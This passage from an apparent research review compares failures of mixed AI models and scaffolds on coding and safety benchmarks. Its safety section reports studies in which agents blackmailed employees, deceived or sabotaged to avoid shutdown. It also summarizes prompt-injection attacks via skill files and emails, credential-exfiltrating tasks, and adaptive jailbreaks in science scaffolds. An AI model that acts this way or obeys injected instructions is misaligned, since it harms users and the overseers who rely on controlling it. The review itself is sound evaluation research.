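Voting removed nearly all the isolated failures, most of which came from one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Voting helped much less with the shared bug, which affected 37.5 percent of programs and still caused 31 percent of the three-program votes to fail. An operator can therefore expect voting to catch mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that many models share.

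### Leading coding agents on the same tasks

Failures also overlap heavily on SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes results from 134 agents on its 500 tasks. The two highest-scoring agents each solved 396. Both failed on 86 tasks (phi = 0.78), compared with about 22 expected if they failed independently. The top ten all failed on 51 tasks, whereas ten agents with those scores that failed independently would almost never all fail on even one.

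Task difficulty seems to explain part of this. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators estimated how long each task would take. They rated 33 percent of the 51 unsolved tasks at over an hour and 14 percent at under 15 minutes. Of the 285 tasks that all ten agents solved, they rated 49 percent at under 15 minutes and none at over four hours.

But a task that people consider quick can still have a faulty test, which can fail any agent whatever its model. The paper cites an automated audit that found quality problems in more than a quarter of the benchmark's tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that faulty tasks alone would not produce such a consistent relationship with human estimates of difficulty.

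It is not possible to separate the effects of models and scaffolds from the leaderboard alone, because fewer than half of the submissions name a single model in a usable form, and developers often adapt the scaffold and the choice of model to each other. "Converged" in the title means that results become more alike near the top of the leaderboard, not that a common scaffold made them so.

### Which causes each design can exclude

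*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI agents can have in common, including training data, a parent model, a vendor, a scaffold and a specification. Changing the vendor may leave most of these in place. For example, agents from two companies may be trained on much of the same public code and then receive the same ambiguous instructions. Ghanem offers no new measurements, but the list helps compare what the experiments control for.

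| Study | What its design can exclude | What could still explain the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | An agent scaffold | Tempting wrong answers, errors in the answer key, shared training data |
| Begin and colleagues | Question difficulty as the reason reruns overlap more than different models do | Difficulty, prompts or training as the source of the remaining overlap between models |
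| Nogueira and colleagues | An agent scaffold; some problems being harder than others | Some tests being harder than others, shared training data |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | The handoff as the only cause; a general change in the service, most likely | Task difficulty, wording of the rules, training, the scaffold |
| Ron and colleagues | Any single scaffold as the source of the main bug | Difficult geometry, the specification, shared training data |
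| Liu and colleagues | None of the main causes | Task difficulty, faulty tests, shared models, shared scaffolds |

Task difficulty is the hardest cause of shared failures to exclude, because it makes even independent agents fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed. Comparing reruns of one model with runs of different models on the same tasks avoids much of the problem. If the failures of two models overlap less than those of two runs of one model, the extra overlap between the reruns must come from something besides the tasks. But the overlap between different models could still be due to difficulty.

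Researchers can identify a poor specification more easily if they read the failures. In their abstract, Ron and colleagues attribute many shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Their analysis supports ambiguity as the cause of some errors in comparing angles, where two readings that are equivalent in exact mathematics gave different results after rounding. The circle bug looks more like a common mistake in geometry. Knight and Leveson's students also made many of their shared mistakes in geometric calculations, so the agents' errors don't have to come from a scaffold or training data.

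Shared training data is a plausible explanation for the common failures in all of these studies, but none of them varies the data between companies. An experiment could train two otherwise similar models on separate data and compare their failures. Comparing models from different companies is a poor substitute because those models also differ in architecture, training methods and overall ability.

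Some evidence suggests that parts of a scaffold could cause shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that one model's errors on different questions were unrelated when it answered each independently. The model began to get groups of questions right or wrong together when every question in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt, or the same random seed. If two models respond to a misleading prompt in the same way, sharing it would make them fail on the same questions, but Ali's experiment does not test whether different models respond in the same way.

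A shared setting can also make models less alike by causing one to fail where others succeed. In another secondary test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a Meta model returned empty replies on 1,352 of 2,000 tasks under the fixed reasoning and length settings, while Mistral Small usually produced an answer under the same length limit. The researchers excluded the tasks with empty replies from the analysis.

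The vendor experiment used only one scaffold, so its 33.1 percent joint failure rate can't show how often Mistral Small and Gemma would have failed together in separate scaffolds. Measuring that would require a crossed design, with each model run in the same two scaffolds.

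## Safety behavior of different models in one scaffold

When a task gives agents a chance to do harm, models from different developers behave very differently in the same scaffold. A scaffold can make several models safer or less safe at once, but it usually affects some much more than others and may leave their behavior less alike than before. So an operator who hopes that a second provider's model will refuse to leak a password when the first would leak it has to check how those particular models behave.

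### Six models with and without a scaffold

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the safety scores of a model on its own still hold when it runs in a scaffold. The six models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each answered up to 2,617 questions directly and in three scaffolds:

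- ReAct, here with only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search;
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the answer and the first copy may revise it once;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for belief in common misconceptions, and a set from Anthropic tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user's views. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored answers.

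On average, 75.9 percent of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1 percent in ReAct, 75.0 percent in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 percent in map-reduce. Map-reduce scored lower partly because three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model calls that each handled part of a question rarely received the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of their loss, while Llama 4 recovered none.

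Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. When Opus 4.6 is excluded, the average fall under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

### How a small average hides large shifts

In a variance decomposition like those used earlier for benchmark scores, the scaffold explains only about 0.5 percent of the variation in these answers, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explains 1.5 percent. But DeepSeek scored 47.5 points higher on TruthfulQA in the multi-agent scaffold than in map-reduce.

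One reason is that each answer is either safe or unsafe, so nearly all the variation lies between individual answers. If a share p of answers is safe, their variance is p(1 − p), which is about 0.194 for the overall rate of 74 percent. The four averages above have a variance of only about 0.0009, or 0.4 percent of the total, which is close to the published share. A seven-point fall in one of the four set-ups therefore looks negligible in this kind of analysis, although it means one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

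The other reason is that opposite shifts cancel out. The table shows how often five of the models resisted agreeing with the user on the sycophancy questions. Gemini is missing because the service supplied a different version of the model.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
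| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

A possible explanation is that map-reduce requires every model to split the question but lets the model word the parts. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions 50 percent of the time, and Llama 4 did so 26 percent of the time. Opus resisted agreeing in 18.7 percent of cases when it mentioned these details and 46.0 percent when it didn't. For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4 and 35.8 percent. This is only a correlation, and DeepSeek doesn't fit it well, since it mentioned these details most often but its score fell by only 4.2 points.

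### Moving the same way and becoming more alike

Models can shift in opposite directions and still converge, because convergence means that the gap between them shrinks, as with benchmark scores. On the sycophancy questions, Opus and Llama 4 shifted in opposite directions and ended up closer together.

A further experiment by Gringras produced shifts in the same direction. All six models answered 300 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA, either directly or through a chain of four calls. In the strictest version, the instructions told the model to check aggressively for bias or misconceptions. The spread in this table is the difference between the highest and lowest model.

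| Test | Changes in score | Spread, direct | Spread, in the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, map-reduce | −16.8 to +18.8 | 38.0 points | 16.0 points |
| BBQ, strict check for bias | −22.0 to −2.3 | 7.6 points | 27.3 points |
| TruthfulQA, strict check for misconceptions | +0.4 to +18.7 | 29.3 points | 11.0 points |

The check for bias lowered every model's score and made the models much less alike. It mainly made them too cautious. On questions where the passage gave a clear answer, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4 to 31.6 percent. A neutral chain with the same number of calls changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points, so the instructions caused these changes, not the extra calls. On TruthfulQA, the models' scores moved closer together partly because Opus started at 98.3 percent and had almost no room to improve.

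These spreads compare a scaffold with no scaffold. In the sycophancy results for ReAct, multi-agent and map-reduce, the resistance rates of two different models differed by an average of 13.5 points when they shared a scaffold and 13.6 points when they did not. Sharing a scaffold did not in general bring the models' rates closer, although the differences were unusually small in map-reduce, averaging 7.0 points.

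### Whether answers predict what an agent does

A model can leak a password when given the tools, even after replying that it never would. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that tests based on short descriptions of hypothetical situations reveal little about agents. Such tests rely on the assumption that a model's replies generalize to its behavior in a scaffold.

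In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in the same position would see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email about a software update. It would have to work out that the update meant its own replacement.

They describe four differences between the two situations:

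| | Questionnaire | Agent | Some of the evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short text that spells out what matters | Long, mixed material, with the important facts buried in it | Small changes in wording can change a model's answer |
| Outputs | Usually a choice between given options | Tool calls that can add up to complex actions | With tools, one model scored 27.3% on a set of time-related questions; a similar one without tools scored 3.9% |
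| Interactions | One reply | Many steps, each affected by earlier results | Attempts to talk a model out of its safety training work better over long conversations |
| Internal processing | No memory or planning supplied by a scaffold | Prompts that organize planning, and stored memory | One scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74% |

The differences are real, but much of this evidence concerns ability. A model that solves more puzzles with a planning prompt has not become more willing to cause harm. Sensitivity to wording is a better objection, because it makes any single answer unreliable. Averaging over many wordings might help, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt it because they think behaviors often differ in kind, not just in degree. Their doubt seems too strong, since researchers can also measure how often an agent behaves a certain way over many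 runs.

The most direct evidence cited comes from research in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even when nobody tried to trick them. Those who cite it concede that both their reasoning and the evidence are preliminary.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares four models, though all come from OpenAI. When GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna ran alone, an automated attack that adapts its requests succeeded on 2 percent of harmful requests with each. In five scaffolds for scientific work, it succeeded on 38 to 60 percent with GPT-5.5 and 8 to 30 percent with GPT-6 Luna. Testing the two models alone would therefore have missed a large difference in their safety as agents.

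### Several developers' models in one scenario

The best-known test of agents from several developers is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, where agents choose a harmful action over failing at their goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that models from all leading providers blackmailed company employees to avoid being shut down, in up to 96 percent of cases. The models could have behaved similarly because they are alike, or because the scenario pushes almost any model toward blackmail.

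*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) criticizes the Anthropic scenarios as contrived and as putting agents under heavy time pressure. It introduces 35 new scenarios, covering five kinds of threat in each of seven industries. While doing routine office work with simulated tools, the agent encounters a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to respond harmfully, for example through deception or sabotage. Ten models from five developers attempted each scenario 25 times in the same scaffold. The researchers also tested versions with the threat, the opportunity or both removed.

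The table shows how often one model from each developer acted harmfully, as judged by GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

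All ten models behaved almost identically when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity. The scaffold and office tasks were therefore not enough to produce harmful behavior, although removing the opportunity also removes the most obvious way to misbehave. When there was both a threat and an opportunity, rates of harmful behavior ranged from 0.2 to 62.1 percent. The scaffold and scenarios were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models.

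A model's developer only roughly predicts how often the model acts harmfully. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 nano acted harmfully in 18.5 percent of runs, more than four times as often as GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues also found that no two models had the same pattern of responses to the five threats. They used only one scaffold, so a different scaffold might raise or lower all the rates.

### Separating the scenario, the scaffold and the model

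In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five models from five developers in OpenClaw on 120 cases in which ordinary material contained malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded in 40 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75 percent with GPT-5.1, with the other three models in between. They also found a pattern shared by several developers' models, and then changed the scaffold for one of those models.

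In OpenClaw, all five models were most vulnerable to instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do particular jobs. Emails were the second most successful route of attack, and web pages were the least successful. When Sonnet ran in the Nanobot scaffold, emails were the most successful route, and in NemoClaw emails and skill files were equally successful. This suggests that the ranking the five models shared was partly due to OpenClaw.

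The evidence for that is weak. The percentages for the other two scaffolds are consistent with 24 cases per route, so the reversal in Nanobot would be a difference of three cases. Wei and colleagues also refined the attacks separately for each route, so the shared ranking may partly reflect how good each set of attacks was. Showing that OpenClaw made the models alike would require running the other four in Nanobot too. Sonnet's overall rate varied by at most 8.6 points between scaffolds, much less than the 35-point spread between models in OpenClaw.

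A scaffold can also make models look equally safe by preventing all of them from finishing their work. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by pairing each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin. In one kind of risky task, installing a software package secretly sends out the user's credentials. Programs check whether the harm happened. A run counts toward the safety score only if the agent can complete the harmless twin.

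The tests covered 11 models and five scaffolds in 51 combinations. Agents of similar ability still differed markedly in how often they caused harm, and highly capable agents were not always safe. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0 percent of the harmless versions of the tasks and caused harm on 20.9 percent of the eligible risky ones. The scaffold affected safety more for stronger models. Weaker models remained vulnerable in every scaffold, so no single scaffold can explain their failures. In ShellBench, by contrast, changing the scaffold had little effect on safety.

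Rates like these don't show whether two models misbehave in the same cases. Given the success rates for each route in OpenClaw, the attacks could have succeeded against both Sonnet and GPT-5.1 in anywhere from 22 to 40 percent of cases.

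## What mixing models buys and what mixing scaffolds buys

Adding a second agent almost always raises the number of tasks that at least one agent solves, but so does running the first agent again. Many studies of mixing leave out that comparison. Those that include it suggest that a second scaffold usually adds about as much as a rerun. A second model can add more, but the measured gains are mostly small or come from very few tasks.

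### What a rerun already adds

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. One run solves 50 of them on average. A second run solves half of the remaining 50, so two runs together solve 75, and five solve about 97. Running a second model with the same chance on each task would also bring the total to 75, so the operator would gain nothing over rerunning the first. The two models would still seem to have complementary strengths, because each would solve about 25 tasks that the other failed.

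A second model does help if it is good at different tasks. Suppose model A solves half of the tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, and model B does the reverse. Each still solves 50 on average. Two runs of A cover 59 tasks, while one run of each model covers 91. With θ again standing for a model's chance of failing a task, and with equal average failure rates, adding B instead of rerunning A increases the share of tasks solved by

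Var(θ_A) − Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

This is zero in the first example and 0.32 in the second. If B is the stronger model, the fair comparison is with two runs of B.

In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), agents had to turn 581 programming problems into formal specifications, which state in precise logic what a correct program must do. Three runs of GPT-5.3-Codex solved 439 problems between them, about 100 more than one run solved. Three different models solved 486 between them, which is 47 more than the three Codex runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 452 by itself. If Gemini was one of the three models, three runs of Gemini might have solved just as many.

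These totals also assume that the operator can recognize a correct attempt. If two agents return different patches for the hotel bug and only one is right, running both helps little unless the operator can tell which.

### One model in several scaffolds

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, all running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Together the scaffolds solved 184 issues. The best one solved 147, the others solved between 102 and 119 each, and only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the best scaffold missed the remaining 37 of the 184 because of its own limits, not the model's.

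Hao and colleagues don't compare the gain from mixing scaffolds with the gain from rerunning one scaffold, but Liu and Han's study provides a rough baseline for reruns. In that study, two runs of the same configuration typically disagree on 13 percent of tasks. If each uncertain task has a 50 percent chance of being solved on each run, two runs disagree on half of them, so 26 percent of tasks are uncertain, or 78 of the 300 issues. Five runs of one scaffold would then together solve about 37 more issues than one run, which equals the whole gain that Hao and colleagues attribute to the scaffolds.

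Chance explains the rest of the pattern less well. Five such reruns would differ on about 73 issues, while the five scaffolds differed on 132. Part of that gap exists because four scaffolds were much weaker than the best one, and GPT-4o may also vary more between runs than the newer models Liu and Han tested. The scaffolds probably did change which issues GPT-4o solved, but the 37 extra issues are not good evidence that mixing scaffolds beats rerunning the best one. The 19 CORE-Bench tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in one scaffold and solved in another also need to be compared with repeated runs in a single scaffold.

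Liu and Han measured the baseline directly by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified and repeating many of the runs unchanged. The table gives results for the 45 hardest tasks. The last column, which covers five of the models, compares the sets of source files edited in two attempts, where 1 means the sets are identical.

| Difference between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) | Similarity of edited files |
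|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| Scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| Model | 26% | 0.74 |

Switching scaffolds changed no more outcomes than a rerun did, and agents edited much the same files. Liu and Han also checked whether each scaffold has tasks that it reliably wins. Using the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which a pair of scaffolds disagreed on a task in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold won both times in five of these cases, and the winner changed in the other seven.

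Much of the 26 percent for a change of model reflects differences in ability, so the figure is less promising than it looks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 22 more of the 45 tasks than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in every scaffold, so swapping them must change nearly half of the outcomes even if Opus solves everything that Qwen does. In 15 cases, only one of the two Qwen models solved the task in each round, and in 10 of those it was the same model both times. This suggests that models differ more consistently than scaffolds do, but the split could be due to chance, and one of the two models is stronger overall.

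*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives similar results on a larger set of about 640 tasks. It compares mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode in pairs, with each of three models. In the nine comparisons, the weaker scaffold solved between 6 and 27 tasks that the better one failed, or 1 to 4 percent of the set. For comparison, one rerun of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would add 3 to 4 percent in Liu and Han's larger task pool. The largest differences came with the model Inkling, where OpenCode solved 66 tasks that Pi failed and Pi solved 18 that OpenCode failed. An operator using Inkling in Pi would get most of the benefit of using both scaffolds by switching to OpenCode.

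A second scaffold can still help when the first has a specific fault. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on Liu and Han's larger pool. OpenCode ended 34 attempts when the model's reply hit the output length limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code reached its limit in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. Raising OpenCode's limit increased its successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

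Switching scaffolds does not fix every such failure. In one run with the same model, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks, but the other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too.

### Several models in one scaffold

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) compared a mixed group of models with retries by a single model. The scaffold offered each of 50 bug-fixing tasks to six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. Each model named a price and estimated its chance of success, and the scaffold used these bids to assign the task. If the first patch failed, a different model made a second attempt. In the single-model condition, GPT-5.2 made both attempts.

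The mixed group solved 29 tasks and GPT-5.2 alone solved 24, a lead of 10 percentage points. The mixed group solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 did not, and GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the mixed group did not. Chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.3). When Fradkin and Krishnan ran the mixed group again, it solved 23 tasks.

They also tried two variants with the same six models, which solved 27 tasks when a central model assigned the work and 28 when the bidders first saw a summary of their own past performance. The four mixed runs average 26.75 tasks, less than three above the single run of GPT-5.2. Fradkin and Krishnan think the original gain came mainly from the variety of models, because central assignment did at least as well as bidding. But the repeated run had the same variety and solved one task fewer than GPT-5.2 alone.

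Improving the scaffold helped much more than mixing models. The original scaffold let a model submit only one patch per attempt, without running any tests. In another scaffold, with a command line and test feedback, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same 50 tasks. Always picking the right model of the six for each task in that scaffold would have raised the total to 42, though some of those five extra tasks may come from having six attempts instead of one.

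Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, separated the effect of mixing models from the effect of combining their answers. They used optimization problems that a program can score, such as packing circles into a square, and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Three agents each proposed a solution. They either all ran the same model or ran Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Then the workflow either picked the proposal with the best score or asked a model to synthesize the three. Ten runs of each combination on three problems gave

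score = 0.182 + 0.188D − 0.010S + 0.046DS

where D is 1 for mixed models and S is 1 for synthesis, and each is otherwise 0. With selection, mixing raised the average score from 0.182 to 0.370. The 95 percent interval for the diversity coefficient runs from 0.073 to 0.299. Synthesis made no clear difference.

However, the gain from mixing models depends on one problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. Without this problem, the diversity coefficient falls from 0.188 to 0.014, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.139. GPT-4o gave the same trivial answer, a constant function, in every run of the problem and scored 0.71. The same-model groups averaged less than 0.1, so they evidently did not use GPT-4o. Three copies of GPT-4o would probably have beaten the mixed group, which averaged 0.57 when the best proposal won.

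Mixing models protected against choosing the wrong one here. That protection can be useful, since each of the three models was best on two of the six problems where their scores clearly differed. It helps less if the operator already knows which model suits a task.

An agent can also switch models during a run. In an experiment published by SWE-bench (2025), mini-SWE-agent chose between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at random before every step. The prompts stayed the same, and both models saw the whole history.

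| Models | Solved, of 50 | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 | 39 | 33 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 20 | 32 |

Each task got only one attempt, so extra attempts can't explain the first result. With five mixtures and 50 tasks, one lead of six tasks could be luck. But in a second test on all 500 tasks, GPT-5 and Sonnet took strict turns and solved 333, again more than either solved alone. This is some of the better evidence that two similarly strong models can help each other in a shared scaffold. It does not show that they fail independently, because they worked on the same attempt.

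Switching models also has a drawback, since the new model has to continue from work it did not do. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied switches between weaker and stronger models of the same family during coding tasks. When a stronger model took over, passing on less of the weaker model's record helped. Summarizing the record was better for savings, and removing it was better for the quality of the result. On the hotel bug, a stronger model that reads ten steps of misguided edits to `count_nights` may keep working on that function when it should look at the invoice page.

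### When agents read each other's work

The scaffold also determines whether agents see each other's answers, and seeing them can remove the benefit of using different models. Ann and colleagues compared several workflows against a baseline of independent proposals. The table shows how much each workflow changed the average score across eight problems.

| Workflow | One model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
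| Chain: each agent revises the previous solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Review: one agent criticizes a solution and another revises it | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate: agents exchange critiques, then a model merges their work | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Plan: one agent divides the problem and others solve the parts | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Separate proposals, which a model then synthesizes | +0.012 | +0.016 |

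The first three workflows helped groups made up of copies of one model and hurt mixed groups. This is partly because independent proposals from mixed models already tend to include one from a model that suits the problem, so interaction has more room to make the results worse. Whatever the cause, the mixed groups did better when their models worked separately.

Ann and colleagues attribute the loss to convergence, reporting that the average distance between agents' solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after it. But in their supplementary table, these numbers are for separate proposals before and after synthesis. In debate, where agents did read each other's work, the distance was 0.312. Repeated samples from one model were also 0.312 apart, so by this measure the mixed proposals were barely more varied than reruns. The fall to 0.229 may largely reflect copying by the synthesizer,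 which reproduced the best proposal at least 80 percent of the time on five of seven problems. The lower scores are therefore better evidence of harm from interaction than the distances.

Criticism can help when a fault is easy to find. In one problem, agents had to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. After debate, mixed groups produced a valid answer in ten of ten runs, compared with two of ten for groups of one model. In another problem, agents had to find a set of numbers in which no three are evenly spaced, where a violation is much harder to spot. Mixed groups produced a valid answer in none of ten runs, compared with six of ten for groups of one model.

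Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents' judgments converge when the agents share their reviews over several rounds. The agents reviewed and scored code, job applications or scientific papers, then received the group's comments. Over five rounds, the variance of the scores fell by about half or more in most settings. The scores also drifted toward the ends of the scale and changed less from round to round. The same trends appeared in 16 mixed-model groups.

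Agreement is sometimes justified. In the coding test, the program improved between rounds, and the overall rate of security flaws fell by up to 50 percent, so the reviewers had some reason to give higher scores. But certain flaws, such as sending a user to an unchecked web address, became more common in code that the reviewers rated as ready to use. Several of these blind spots appeared with models from different companies, and they persisted when different models wrote and reviewed the code.

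The hiring test gives clearer evidence of harm. Ganesh and colleagues told one reviewer to favor stereotypical candidates for two rounds, then removed the instruction. The other reviewers' scores had become biased by then and stayed biased, even when every reviewer ran a different model. In a group like this, a second provider's model is not an independent check once it has read the first model's opinion.

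### What a second agent costs

Running a second, independent attempt on every task adds the full cost of that attempt. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the average cost per task was $2.90 for the Claude Code runs and $2.30 for OpenAI's Astra, so one attempt with each would cost $5.20. If a reliable test can detect failed attempts, the operator can run Claude Code first and use Astra only on the tasks it fails. With a failure rate of 20 percent, the average would be 2.90 + 0.2 × 2.30 = $3.36 per task.

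Coordinating several models uses extra tokens. In MarketBench, the mixed group used 5.82 million tokens, compared with 4.37 million for GPT-5.2 alone, partly because several models inspected each task before one was assigned to it. The mixed group used about 10 percent more tokens per solved task. Switching between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 within a run was cheaper, at about 30 cents per task, roughly midway between the costs of the two models.

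The choice of scaffold can matter more for cost than for success. These are Liu and Han's average costs per attempt on the 45 hardest tasks, from the first run of each configuration.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (yuan) | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| HY4-Preview (yuan) | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (yuan) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (dollars) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

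Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. But the scaffold with the shortest prompt is not always the cheapest to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task and Claude Code took 104, and each step resent the growing history.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, one attempt in Claude Code cost as much as three or four in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36. An operator who can reliably test solutions would probably solve more tasks by making several attempts in OpenCode than by making one in Claude Code.

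Other studies find large cost differences between scaffolds. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 5- to 30-fold cost gap between Pi and Claude Code on small coding tasks. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Berkeley study of seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Changing the scaffold moved pass rates by only a few points but multiplied costs.

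A fair test of mixing should therefore keep both the budget and the number of attempts equal. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tests reruns at equal budget, comparing one SWE-agent run with three independent runs that each get a third of the money.

### What an operator can do

An operator can estimate the value of adding a second model by running the first model twice and the second model once on their own tasks. Suppose the first model fails 60 of 300 tasks. If a rerun solves 20 of those and the second model solves 30, adding the second model solves ten more tasks than rerunning the first. The same test works for a second scaffold.

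A few dozen tasks are too few to compare two scaffolds reliably. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Repeating runs also helps. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each of several agent and model pairings 52 times on one machine-learning task. The larger model was clearly better on average, but a single run of each would have favored the smaller one 28 percent of the time.

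The tasks should have no answers online, or the agents should have no web access. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71 percent of attempts. Agents that copy the same fix will appear to succeed together, whatever their abilities.

When agents act as backups for each other, their first attempts should be separate. Ann and colleagues recommend that two or three different models propose solutions without seeing each other's work, and that a program then rank the results. They would allow criticism and revision only where a program can identify specific violations, and would check the chosen solution with a stricter test than the one used for ranking. This approach suits code with good tests. Where no such test exists, the operator must rely on voting or human judgment, and voting among coding agents removed isolated mistakes much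 better than shared ones.

Changing only the provider did little to reduce joint failures in the vendor experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. An operator can also vary the specification, the tools and the checks. On the hotel bug, one agent might receive only the guest's complaint, while the other also receives the billing rules. One might search with the built-in tool and the other from a command line. A person who has seen neither patch could write the test for the invoice page.

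The main reason to vary these parts is that shared failures seem to come from them. The studies above did not test this by varying the parts one at a time. If the operator already knows that a tool hides files or a limit cuts off replies, fixing the fault for every agent is simpler than adding a second agent that avoids it.

Agents with different models and scaffolds can still depend on the same software. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, Aider and mini-SWE-agent all connect to providers through the LiteLLM library. A fault in how LiteLLM handles requests could affect all three at once, so an operator who wants a backup agent for outages should check that it connects differently.
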